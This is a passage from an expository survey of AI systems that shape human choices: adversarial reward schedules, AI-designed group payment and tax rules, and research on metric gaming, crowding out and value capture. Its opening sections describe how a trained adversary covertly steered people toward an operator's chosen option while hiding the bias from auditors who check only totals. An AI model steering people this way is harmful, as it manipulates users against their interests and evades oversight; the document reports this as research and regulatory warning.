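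The 262 people who played against RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. Two slightly different versions scored 70.4% and 69.2%. Both beat every other entry, and they beat the best fixed schedule by about five percentage points. The conclusion that mathematical models work best therefore holds for the fixed track but not for the competition as a whole.

#### What it cost the participants

A participant who always chose the target would win exactly 25 rewards, and one who chose at random would average the same. To do better, participants had to notice when each side gave rewards. Those who played against the other algorithms managed this to some extent, averaging around 29 rewards, but those who played against RaCaS averaged only about 25.4.

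The RaCaS participants who chose the target 40% to 60% of the time won 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest. Their choices may not have caused all of that gap, since a person who happened to find rewards on the non-target side would both earn more and choose that side more often. The comparison between algorithms is better evidence of a cost, because the organisers assigned people to them at random. The cost was only a few cents, though, and people might explore more carefully if they had more to lose.

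Shani-Narkiss and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that people value regularity for its own sake, but acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate this from other explanations, such as a sense of control. A simpler explanation is also possible, because RaCaS hid the other side's rewards. A participant who ignored patterns and chose whichever side had given more reward would also have favoured the target. Repeating the experiment with the same hidden rewards but no rhythm would show how much the rhythm added.

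### A system that learns to steer

An experiment on almost the same task suggests that the rhythm may not have been essential. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used no psychological principle. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices, using data from 484 people who had played the two-option game under ordinary schedules. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, which placed the rewards in the game and was itself rewarded whenever the network chose the target option. The adversary played many games against the network because training against real people would have taken far too many games.

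The researchers then tried the adversary on 157 new people. The first network tracked each person's choices, and the adversary used that network's predictions to place the next reward, again with 25 rewards for each side. People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated players.

The researchers found that the adversary rewarded the target when the person was likely to choose it, and rewarded the other side when the person was unlikely to choose that side. RaCaS used the same trick, and the adversary had learned it from data. The two experiments had different participants, so their near-identical scores can be compared only loosely. Still, if hiding rewards is enough to reach 70%, an operator could steer people this way with records of past choices and enough computing time, without a theory of human motivation.

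Dezfouli and colleagues applied the same method to two other tasks, a test of response inhibition (the ability to hold back an action) and a game of social exchange. In both, the adversary moved people towards the behaviour the researchers had set as its target. For the social game, they trained one adversary to produce an unfair outcome and another to produce a fair one, changing only the adversary's reward.

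Like the calculated points and the learned messages, these techniques work for whatever target the operator enters, including one that costs people money. In the competition, the target was one side of the screen, and people shifted their choices towards it even though sticking with it earned them less than exploring would have.

Such covert steering would be difficult to detect from outside. RaCaS gave each side exactly 25 rewards in every session, so an inspector who checked only the totals would have found nothing wrong. To see the bias, the inspector would need the order of the rewards and each person's choices. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues warn regulators that an operator could appear to meet strict rules and still harm its users.

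There is probably a limit to how far hidden reward schedules can steer people. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, how well a nudge works depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours. Nobody in these experiments had a prior reason to prefer one side of the screen to the other, so the results do not show that a hidden schedule could lead people to something they dislike. They are more relevant to small, repeated choices between similar options, where people have no firm preference and rely on past rewards.

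## Incentive rules designed by AI for groups

A tax or a profit-sharing rule sets the payoffs of many people at once, whereas a hidden reward schedule steers one person at a time, with rewards that depend only on that person's choices. Under a group rule, each person's best choice may depend on what the others do, and a change that helps some may hurt the rest. Economists call the search for good group rules mechanism design.

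Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had an AI design the rule for sharing out a common fund in an investment game. Four players receive coins in every round, and each decides how many to put into the fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the rule divides it among the players, who also keep whatever they held back. In the most unequal version, one player receives 10 coins a round and the other three receive 2 each.

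The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, began with three rules named after positions in political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what she put in. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund according to what fraction of her coins each player contributed, so giving 2 coins out of 2 counts as much as giving 10 out of 10. The table shows how many coins the richer player and each poorer player would have at the end of a round if the poorer players contributed all their coins.

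| Rule | Richer player contributes everything | Richer player contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.4 and 6.4 | 12.4 and 2.4 |
| Libertarian | 16 and 3.2 | 10 and 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 6.4 and 6.4 | 10 and 3.2 |

Under both egalitarian rules, the richer player does better by keeping her coins, which leaves the others with less. The libertarian rule gives her a reason to contribute, but she ends up with five times as much as anyone else. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, her best choice also depends on what the others contribute. If they contribute nothing, she gets the whole fund back, so she does best by contributing everything.

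In an experiment with 756 people, players' behavior was largely consistent with these numbers. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon learned to contribute, but the richer player did not increase her contributions.

### Training a rule to win votes

Koster and colleagues trained the AI to design a rule that players would vote for, without giving it a definition of fairness. They call this method Democratic AI. They first built simulated players, as Dezfouli and colleagues had done for the two-option game. These were neural networks trained on about 4,000 sets of pilot data to predict how much a person would contribute next.

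The simulated players also had to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much each rule had paid her relative to her endowment, the coins she received each round. The researchers therefore set the chance of voting for rule A over rule B at

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d)),

where d is her total payout under A minus her total under B, measured in endowments. If A pays her one endowment more, she votes for it about 80% of the time.

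Another neural network then designed the rule. In each round, it received the players' endowments and contributions and returned each player's share of the fund. The researchers trained it against the liberal egalitarian rule because that rule had won a tournament among many mixtures of the three original rules. In each of 10,000 training steps, they ran 512 simulated games under each rule and adjusted the network to win more votes. They then tried the learned rule on new people, used the results to improve the simulated players, and trained the network again.

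The voting formula favours redistribution. One coin is half the endowment of a player who receives 2 coins, but a tenth of the endowment of a player who receives 10. When the vote is close, moving a coin from the richer player to a poorer one therefore gains more support than it loses, as long as the richer player keeps contributing.

The resulting rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, with a penalty for free riders. It paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

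### How real players voted

In the main experiments, people played ten rounds with an equal split, then ten under each of two competing rules. They voted on which of the two to use for four more paid rounds. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

| Opponent of the learned rule | Votes cast | Share for the learned rule |
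|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on "rational" players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

All of these majorities were statistically significant. The paper gives a sample of 2,508 for the first three comparisons, although the votes add up to 3,260. The closest result was against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, the learned rule won only 47.4% of the votes against it, which was not reliably different from half.

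The fourth opponent was a rule trained the same way, but with simulated players who maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, this rule paid mostly the three poorer players, who held three quarters of the votes. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players lost out too. With equal endowments, the two rules were nearly identical and received nearly equal support.

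The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They responded less to what players had contributed and gave too little to poorer players who had been generous.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the same researchers, describes a later version that starts from a random rule, so nobody has to design opponents for it. After about seven cycles of voting and retraining, its rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. The researchers also warn that participants who know their behaviour will train the rule may act differently to influence it.

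### A shared resource that can run out

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to maximise the total amount players kept, rather than their votes. In their game, a manager hands out resources from a pool of at most 200 units. Each of four players keeps some of what she receives and returns the rest, which grows by 40%. If everyone keeps 29%, the pool can last indefinitely. A player who keeps more may earn more, but if all four do, the pool runs out and the game ends.

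The first experiment had 640 participants, with 40 groups under each of four rules. When the manager gave everyone equal amounts, only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds. When it gave players amounts proportional to what they had just returned, 60% lasted, but never with all four players still active. A player who returned nothing received nothing, and so could never return anything again. An even mixture of the two rules kept 30% of games going for all 40 rounds, all with four players still active.

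Under the learned rule, 65% of games lasted, more than half of them with everyone still active. Players earned roughly 150% more than under the proportional rule, the best of the simple rules, and their earnings were more equal. The AI gave fairly equal amounts when the pool was full and favoured those who replenished it when it was low. It cut off players who returned too little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back.

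The researchers turned this behaviour into a simple formula that mixes equal and proportional shares. The weight on equal shares is (R/200)²², where R is the size of the pool.

| Pool | Weight on equal shares | Units for a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

A free rider is therefore almost excluded until the others have nearly refilled the pool, and then she gets another chance.

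In a second experiment, this formula earned players about as much as the AI did and divided the money more equally. The researchers then retrained the AI on more data and compared it with the formula again, using 80 groups for each. Players earned more in total under the new AI, but they rated the formula fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again.

The comparison was not quite fair to the AI's rule, because players under the formula had read a clear description of how it worked, while the others had read only that the manager wanted everyone to make as much money as possible. Players under the AI's rule might have liked it better with a fuller explanation. The ratings also do not measure how well players understood the formula, since nobody asked them to predict what it would do. Still, the result suggests that a designer can use AI to discover a good rule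 and then replace it with one that people can read, with little loss.

A further experiment tested whether the AI's advantage depended on players being inexperienced. Over three consecutive games, players' total takings rose under the AI and fell under the proportional rule. However, the game had only one pool, and the manager could see every player. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies a harder case, a network in which each member is also a local pool and exchanges resources only with neighbours.

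### Taxes and workers that learn together

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) used AI to set taxes in a simulated economy of four or ten workers, who gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. At the start of each tax year, an AI planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, and the workers later receive equal shares of the revenue.

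Training uses two learning loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the workers learn to get the most after-tax income for the least effort. In the outer loop, the planner learns which tax rates produce the best result once the workers have responded. Training is unstable because every new tax changes what the workers should do. If the planner starts too early, it may rate a tax as bad when the poor results come from untrained workers. The researchers therefore introduced labour costs and taxes gradually, and exposed the workers to random tax rates before the planner began to learn.

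One measure of success was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income, and equality runs from 0 to 1. An economy with an income of 100 and an equality of 0.5 scores 50, while one with an income of 80 and an equality of 0.7 scores 56. The planner would choose the second, although it produces a fifth less.

The researchers compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. In a simple economy where the formula is known to be optimal, the planner found nearly the same rates. In the trading economy, it scored 12% higher than the formula with four workers and 8.6% higher with ten.

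The formula did worse partly because it assumes that one worker's response to a tax does not affect another's income. In the simulation, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins reduced the earnings of the two least skilled workers, who never earned that much. The most skilled worker bought less wood and stone from them, and prices fell. The workers also learned to alternate between high-income and low-income years to reduce their tax, but the planner kept its advantage.

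#### What was tested with people

The 2022 results come from simulation. An earlier paper of the same name, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), also reports a test with just over 100 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Groups of four played five-minute games for money under different taxes. When scored by equality multiplied by productivity, the AI's tax did about as well as the Saez formula and significantly better than no tax. On a measure that gave more weight to poorer players, it did better than no tax, the Saez formula and a version of US federal tax.

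This was a limited test of the method. The researchers used one fixed schedule instead of a planner that adapted each year, and they removed trading because they could not make it easy enough to use. Without trade, they could not test whether a tax on a rich buyer hurts poor sellers. People also did things that the simulated workers had not, such as blocking others from resources and trapping them in corners. Zheng and colleagues say they do not endorse the schedule for real economies.

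Real voters might not accept it either. Tacchetti and colleagues note that the original study's marginal rates exceeded 50% at every income level and reached 80% for people on lower incomes. David Parkes co-wrote both that review and the two AI Economist papers.

The ranking of taxes also depends on the designer's measure. In the simulations, the Saez formula always beat the US federal tax when the measure gave poorer workers more weight, but often lost to it when the measure was equality multiplied by productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the planner's advantage also depends on the measure, and on the assumption that people will not respond in ways the simulation leaves out.

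### Votes as a standard of fairness

Training on votes means the designer doesn't have to choose between equality and productivity, but a vote does not measure how much each person gains or loses. A rule that gives three players one more coin each and takes nine from the fourth would probably win by three votes to one, although the group loses six coins. *LLM Economist* (2025) reports that majorities exploited minorities in a simulated economy where language models played the workers and voted.

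Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their 2022 paper but argue that it is less acute in their game, where the poorer players outnumber the richer one, as in real societies. For other uses, they suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective, much as laws protect minorities in a democracy.

The first reply works only when the minority is well off. Even then, the richer player's best protection was that she could withhold contributions the others needed, which is why the rule that paid mostly the poorer players failed. A minority that had nothing the majority wanted, or could not withhold what it had, would not have that protection. Adding safeguards to the objective could help, but the designer would again need a view about fairness to decide which interests to protect and how strongly.

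Designers also decide who votes, which rules to compare, and how to count the votes. Tacchetti and colleagues accept that recruiting people online and using a simple majority can exclude legitimate minority views. They suggest choosing participants more carefully, using better voting rules, and letting people discuss the options, perhaps with help from language models.

It is also unclear how well approval in a game predicts approval of a real policy. Players in the 2022 study could earn at most £8, and their votes affected only four more rounds. They learned the rules by playing, without an explanation, and did not know that an AI had designed one of them. Koster and colleagues leave open whether people would trust such a rule if they knew an AI had designed it. To make their rule easier to inspect, they gave the AI no memory of earlier rounds, so a two-dimensional chart can show how it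 divides the fund.

They also deny that their results support government by AI. They see the method as a way to develop proposals for elected representatives to accept or reject. Tacchetti and colleagues add that training on votes captures only a limited part of democracy, leaving out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership.

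## How people respond to scores: gaming, lost motivation and changed values

People find ways around rules, as the simulated workers did when they learned to reduce their tax, but a score can also change what people enjoy and want. Suppose an AI tutor gives a student points for completing exercises. She might choose easy ones to collect more points, even though she still wants to learn. This is metric gaming. Working for points might also reduce her own interest in the subject, which is called crowding out. Or she might come to care about the points instead of the learning, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.

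While a tutor gives points for exercises, its records may show many exercises and little learning whether a student is gaming the score, has lost interest or has changed her values. The differences appear when the points stop. A student who was gaming the score can go back to the exercises that teach her most. If she has lost interest, she will study less than if the tutor had never offered points. If her values have changed, an evening of study without points may feel wasted, and she may look for another score to chase. Real people can show a mixture of these responses, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

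### Why a score draws effort from what it misses

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more heavily decisions depend on a social statistic, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to track.

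The tutor example shows how this can happen without cheating. Each session lasts 60 minutes, and every exercise earns one point. The student learns 1 unit from an easy exercise, which takes two minutes, and 8 units from a hard one, which takes ten.

| What she does for 60 minutes | Exercises | Points | Units of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy exercises | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Hard exercises | 6 | 6 | 48 |

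The easy session earns her five times as many points, but she learns about a third less from it. Her choice depends on how much she cares about points. If a unit of learning is worth 1 to her and a point is worth p, the easy session is worth 30 + 30p and the hard one 48 + 6p. She chooses the hard session if p is below 0.75. A mild interest in points does no harm, but a prize or a public ranking could push p above 0.75 and make her switch to the easy session.

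*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who gives a worker several tasks, where the burden on the worker depends only on the total attention given to all of them. Paying more for one task then draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure performance on one task, the weaker the rewards should be for any others that take attention from it. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure part of the work well and the worker responds strongly to pay.

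Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of that policy expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and skill in writing and speaking, which the tests did not measure. Some teachers might also cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention one in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

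Giving no points is the tutor's equivalent of paying a fixed wage. The student in the example would then choose the hard session and learn 48 units, but only if she is willing to study without points. If she would watch television instead, giving points is better, because she then learns 30 units rather than none.

The tutor could also improve the score by giving more than 5 points for a hard exercise, so that the hard session earns more than the easy one. To choose the number, the tutor needs a rough estimate of how much each exercise teaches. A larger reward also lets students earn more points by cheating. At 8 points each, a student who copied one hard answer a minute would earn 480 points in an hour and learn nothing. The formal guarantee against loops does not cover copying.

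### Two apps that people learned to game

Duolingo, a language-learning app, gives experience points for lessons and ranks its users every week in groups of 30. Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues (2022), in *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning*, analysed 357 posts and 30,618 comments from its forums and interviewed 15 users. People described repeating stories or the first lessons because these earned points with the least effort. Some objected when Duolingo added new lessons, because this made it harder to earn every reward.

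The weekly leagues made the points hard to ignore. One user complained of dropping out of the top league after scoring "only" 800 points in a week, although the daily goal the app described as extreme, 50 points, adds up to 350 a week. An interviewee who was sure everyone else in the group was cheating decided to cheat just once to avoid demotion, and then could not stop. Another user practised until 3 am and developed repetitive strain in the wrist and shoulder.

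These accounts show how gaming happens but not how common it is, because Hadi Mogavi and colleagues searched the forums for words such as "cheat", "misuse" and "harmful", and interviewed only people who had misused the points. They did not measure how much anyone learned. Some users said they were playing for fun and learning the language elsewhere, so chasing points may not have hurt their learning much.

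For *Counterproductive effects of gamification*, Diefenbach and Müssig (2019) interviewed in depth one user of Habitica, a task manager built like a role-playing game, and then followed 45 people who used the app for two weeks. All 45 experienced some effects that worked against the app's purpose. One of the more common was that the app punished people at especially productive times, because they were too busy to tick off their tasks before the deadline. Less commonly, people relabeled a task as a habit with no due date so that the app could not punish them for missing it.

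Only the relabelling is gaming. More often, an honest, hard-working person loses points because the app records the tick but not the work, and stricter checks on cheating would not help her. The more often people experienced such effects, the less appropriate they found the reward system, and the effects also predicted how their motivation changed over the two weeks. Everyone in the study used the app, so the study cannot show whether they would have got more done without it. *Gamification of Behavior Change* therefore goes too far in describing Habitica's point system as "actively harmful".

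### When rewards weaken motivation

To test for crowding out, psychologists usually reward some people for an activity and not others, then stop the reward and measure how much each group does the activity by choice. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 such experiments in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), and gave further detail in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001). The table shows the average effects in standard deviations. A negative number means people who had received the reward later did less of the activity by choice than people who had not.

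| Reward | Effect on later free choice (d) |
|---|---|
| Praise | +0.33 |
| Tangible reward that people did not expect | +0.01 |
| Expected reward for working on the task | −0.40 |
| Expected reward for finishing the task | −0.44 |
| Reward for doing well, when everyone got the maximum | −0.15 |
| Reward for doing well, when some people got less | −0.88 |

The figure for finishing a task excludes one outlying study, and the 1999 paper gives −0.36. The −0.88 figure comes from only six comparisons but may be the most relevant to apps, since most point systems give some people less than others. "Tangible" here includes symbolic awards such as trophies.

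To explain the pattern, Deci and colleagues theorize that a reward can increase someone's interest in an activity by showing her that she is good at it, but can also reduce her interest by making her feel controlled. Five studies tested this directly by varying how praise was given. Praise that informed people raised their later motivation (d = 0.66), while praise that pressured them lowered it (d = −0.44).

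Rewards for working on a task weakened motivation about twice as much in children (−0.43) as in college students (−0.21), and praise had no clear benefit for children. The harm to children's motivation from tangible rewards lasted at least a week.

Other researchers dispute how widely rewards harm intrinsic motivation. Cameron and Pierce concluded from a 1994 meta-analysis that the harm was limited and easy to prevent. Deci and colleagues objected that this analysis mixed boring tasks with interesting ones, sometimes measured motivation while the reward was still available, and discarded about 20% of the results as outliers, compared with 4% in their own meta-analysis. Cameron and Pierce responded with another meta-analysis, written with Katherine Banko, and called the pervasive harm of rewards a myth in its subtitle (*Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*).

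The objection to mixing tasks is fair, since someone who finds a task boring has little interest to lose. But the main analysis by Deci and colleagues covered only tasks that people found at least moderately interesting, so its conclusions are limited to such tasks. The results also depend on the measure. Tangible rewards clearly reduced how much people later chose to do the task (−0.34) but barely changed how interested they said they were (−0.07). The experiments date from 1971 to 1996, when researchers seldom registered their plans in advance, so publication bias may have inflated the average effects, as it seems to have done for nudges.

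A larger analysis, *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), combined data on 212,468 people in schools, workplaces and physical activities. People's own motivation predicted how well they performed whether or not they had incentives, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.45. Motivation was the better predictor of quality, and incentives of quantity. When incentives depended directly on performance, people's own motivation predicted performance less strongly, which is consistent with crowding out. These correlations do not show what would happen if an operator added points, but they suggest that points suit work where quantity matters most, such as vocabulary drills, better than work like a thesis chapter.

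#### A fine for late parents

The best-known field study of crowding out used a penalty instead of a reward. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted how many parents collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging 10 shekels for each child collected more than ten minutes late, and the other four did not. Lateness at the six centres nearly doubled. The fine ended after twelve weeks, but lateness there stayed high.

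*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, set out to retest the usual interpretation, which is that the fine turned extra care into something parents could buy. On this view, a late parent was no longer imposing on a teacher but paying for a service. But the fine also gave parents information. They may have feared a worse consequence, such as losing their place, and then learned that being late cost only 10 shekels. An app that deducts a few points for a missed task could similarly make skipping the task feel like a purchase, or show users that the penalty is smaller than they feared.

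Fines do not always have this effect. A year after a French city began charging parents for lateness, the outcome was the opposite of Haifa's. The city had involved parents in the decision and explained that lateness was a burden on staff. Its charge rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and it could exclude children as a last resort. Any of these differences might explain the result, or the penalty might simply have been harder to ignore.

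#### Do calculated points have this effect?

Calculated points have several of the features that did the most harm in the experiments. People expect them, they depend on performance, and the water-drinking chatbot deducted points for every failure. But points have no cash value and show people which action is worth most, so they may work more like informative praise.

The chatbot trial found no sign of crowding out after the points stopped, but this is weak evidence because the groups were small and few people drink water at lunch for enjoyment. A better test would use an activity people already enjoy, such as drawing or playing an instrument, and would continue for some weeks after the points stopped. The chair-design experiment of 2026 used a suitable activity, but its scored phase always came last, so it could not show whether people enjoyed designing less after the scoring ended. *Removing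 Gamification* (Seaborn, 2021) describes the effect of removing features such as points as a long-standing question in the field.

### When the score becomes the goal

With gaming and crowding out, a person can still see that the score is not what she wanted. Value capture is more troubling because it can change the standard she would use to notice a problem. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) defines it by three conditions: a person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming; her surroundings present her with a simpler version of them, often a number; and that version comes to dominate her reasoning without her adapting it to her own circumstances.

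One of Nguyen's examples is a couple who went on holiday with a relative of his. The couple refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners because they had not yet met their daily Fitbit goals. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship; the step count was just clearer than the value of either.

A person may not notice such a change, because her stated values can stay the same. Nguyen describes an academic who would still say she cares about truth and understanding, but judges each article by its citations and the rank of the journal. Similarly, the student with the to-do list might still say she wants to write a good thesis, but judge each day by the points she earned.

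People can use a number as a rough guide without value capture. Someone who wants to feel better in her body can aim for a step count, check after a few months whether she does feel better, and change or drop the goal if she does not. She is still judging the step count by the richer value it was meant to serve. But Nguyen says he has heard many people describe starting this way and realising years later that they had forgotten the original purpose.

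#### Why it might be harmful

People often choose these scores freely, so it is hard to say what is wrong with them. Nguyen is undecided on whether they reduce autonomy, and he rests his argument on the claim that values work better when people adjust them in light of experience. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance through the standard difficulty grades and was miserable. Someone captured by the grades would have taken the misery as a reason to train harder. Nguyen instead began to look for elegant climbs and to do them with as much control as he could, and he came home restored and happy.

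Large institutions cannot allow such adjustments, because they can only add up and compare a measure that means the same thing everywhere. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. England once measured land in hides, and a hide was enough land to support a family. The unit was useful, but only local people could judge how much land a family needed. An acre is the same size in a fertile valley and a desert, so a distant official can work with it, but it does not show how many families the land will feed. If someone adopts an institution's measure as her own value, that value will leave out whatever the institution had to leave out.

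Nguyen's book *The Score*, published in January 2026, takes the argument to a wider audience. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, it opens with how he nearly left philosophy because he had absorbed the profession's journal rankings and grown bored with what he wrote to climb them. Nguyen also asks why scores give so much pleasure in games and so much misery elsewhere. Part of his answer, according to a reader's notes in *The Score by C. Thi Nguyen*, is that people can leave a game but cannot easily opt out of the measures that govern their working lives.

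#### The case for simple measures

One reply is that people need simple measures to get anything done. Someone who wants to be healthy may be more likely to act with a specific goal, such as walking 8,000 steps. Measures also let people act together. A country that wants to raise its vaccination rate has to agree on how to count it. Nguyen accepts both points. He says that value capture is not always wrong, and he proposes a "value federalism" in which people share measures for problems such as climate change and keep their own standards for things like fitness or music.

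So the disagreement is mainly about how much harm scores do, and how often. The evidence for the benefits is better. Calculated points helped people finish their essays, and adaptive step goals got people moving on more days. Neither trial measured whether participants' values had narrowed.

The evidence for value capture is mostly observational. Nguyen relies on a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who found that most prospective law students seemed to care directly about a magazine's ranking of law schools once it appeared. Nguyen notes that some had a practical reason to care, because employers look at the rankings too. More direct testimony comes from a Duolingo user interviewed by Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, who had come to see real learning as an obstacle to success in the game. The chair designers, by contrast, partly resisted an arbitrary score, but they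 saw it for only five minutes.

A trial could test the two views. Researchers might give new exercisers a watch that either shows a daily step score or records their steps silently. Six months later, they could offer everyone a choice between a walk and a swim, which earns no steps. If the people who saw scores exercised more than the others, enjoyed it as much, and took the swim when they preferred swimming, the score would have served as a tool. If they chose the walk despite preferring the swim, or called a day without steps a waste, the score would have begun to replace their values. A score could also increase exercise while changing people's values, and each person would then have to decide whether the extra exercise was worth that change.

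Part of Nguyen's criticism may not apply to personal software. A Fitbit counts steps the same way for everyone, but the to-do-list app starts from values that the student enters and can change. But it still records each goal as a single number. If she spends a morning reading and realizes that the chapter asks the wrong question, that may be her best work of the month, but the app will give her no points for it.

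### Remedies and what they cost

Audits are the usual answer to false reports. Suppose the student can earn 3 points by ticking off a draft she has not written, and the app checks one draft in ten. If she earns nothing for the draft when caught and also loses points as a penalty, the penalty has to exceed 27 points for cheating to lose her points on average (at 27 she breaks even, since 0.9 × 3 = 0.1 × 27). The checks also affect honest users, who have to let the app see their drafts. If one check in a hundred wrongly finds a draft missing, an honest user loses more than 27 points for work she did. Audits don't stop the student from choosing easy exercises, since she really completes them.

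An operator can make a score harder to game by changing it. Duolingo users suggested reducing the points for a lesson each time someone repeats it, which would remove the main reason to keep repeating the first one. But people who planned around the old rule may feel cheated. One interviewee paid for a hacking tool in protest at a change in how Duolingo awarded points and at getting no reply to several emails.

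Hiding the measure prevents people from aiming at it, but it also prevents them from learning from it or spotting its mistakes. Calculated points would not work if they were hidden, because they help a short-sighted person only if she can see them when she chooses.

Lowering the stakes gives people less reason to game the score. In the tutor example, a student who values a point at 1 picks the easy session, but she would pick the hard one if she valued it at 0.5. The operator could drop prizes and make rankings optional, as all 15 of the Duolingo interviewees wanted. Lower stakes should also reduce crowding out, provided that people feel less pressure. The disadvantage is for people who need the incentive. Someone who opens the app only to keep her place in a league may stop studying when the league is removed.

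Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest separating tasks that are easy to measure from those that are not. The tutor could hold vocabulary drills and conversation practice in separate sessions and award points only for the drills, so that the drills no longer take time from conversation. The student would then have less freedom to divide her time.

To find out whether a score still serves its purpose, someone has to measure the outcome separately. A language learner could have a conversation with a teacher every few months that earns no points. This takes time and perhaps money, subjects her to another assessment, and the result comes long after she could have changed course. The conversation also has to stay separate from the score, because if the operator awards points for it, she has a reason to rehearse, as the teachers had a reason to teach to the test.

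An outside test will not fix value capture, because the learner may adopt the test result as her new score. She needs to ask periodically whether the score still represents something she wants, which means temporarily giving up the clarity that made it attractive. Nguyen does not think this is easy. Near the end of *The Score*, he considers whether people can stop playing somebody else's game and admits, "I don't have a great answer here" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Book Review*).

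## Who decides what counts as a better choice

Judging whether a score still serves its purpose requires a standard other than the score. Suppose a man tells a fitness app that he wants to run after work but watches television on four evenings out of five. The app can improve his choices only if its operator has a view about on which evenings he chose badly. The operator could judge by what he does, what he says he wants, what he would want if he were informed and calm, what experts think is good for him, or what he is later glad he did.

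### One evening, five standards

Economists have traditionally inferred people's preferences from their choices, so that no one else has to judge what is better for them. By that standard, television is better for a man who watches it instead of going running. But his choices also depend on his surroundings. He will probably watch more television if the remote is on the sofa and his running shoes are in the loft than if the two were swapped, so what he does is only partial evidence of what he prefers.

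Running is the better choice if we go by what the man says. But saying so takes no effort, and he may think a fitness app expects that answer. Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* suggests asking, more specifically, which choice a person would want himself to make if he faced the same situation again. In Ferreira's example, a woman looks back a week later on a choice between a chocolate bar and an apple. If she would want herself to take the chocolate, it counts as better for her. The man might likewise stand by an evening spent watching a good film but regret one spent flicking between channels.

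He might also answer differently if he knew more about the benefits of running, or if he decided before he was tired. To work out what he would want when informed and calm, someone has to decide which parts of his thinking are mistakes. Suppose a run takes away 4 units of comfort tonight and adds 10 units of health later in life. If he counts the later benefit in full, he should run. If he counts it at 30%, it is worth only 3 units and he should stay in. An operator who considers this heavy discounting an error will correct for it and conclude that he really wants to run, while one who considers it part of his values will conclude that he wants to stay in. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew makes this point in *Nudging for changing selves* (2023), using the example of a person who could raise a monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. Whether a calm, rational version of that person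 would pay more depends on how much a rational person may discount the future, and theorists disagree about that.

A doctor would probably advise a man to run instead of watching television. She knows more than he does about heart disease, but she may not know that watching television is the only thing he and his teenage son still do together. Experts are more reliable on what running does for his heart than on how much his heart should matter compared with time with his son.

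Finally, he would probably be glad afterwards if he ran. Pettigrew describes almost the same evening, in which someone leaves a warm sofa, a cup of tea and a good book because "I'll be glad I did it". The philosopher Elizabeth Harman, who named this kind of reasoning, accepts that it can seem sensible in such a case but argues that it is unreliable in general, since people can be glad of a choice because it changed them.

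### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein's test, that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves", rules out relying on the doctor alone, but it doesn't specify which of the man's own judgements to use. The economist Robert Sugden complained in 2016 that *Nudge* switches between two readings of the test. On the first, a nudge helps people who know they have a self-control problem. On the second, it gives people what they would have chosen without their errors. He thought that few people would admit to a self-control problem, and that the appeal to error-free choices was simply paternalism.

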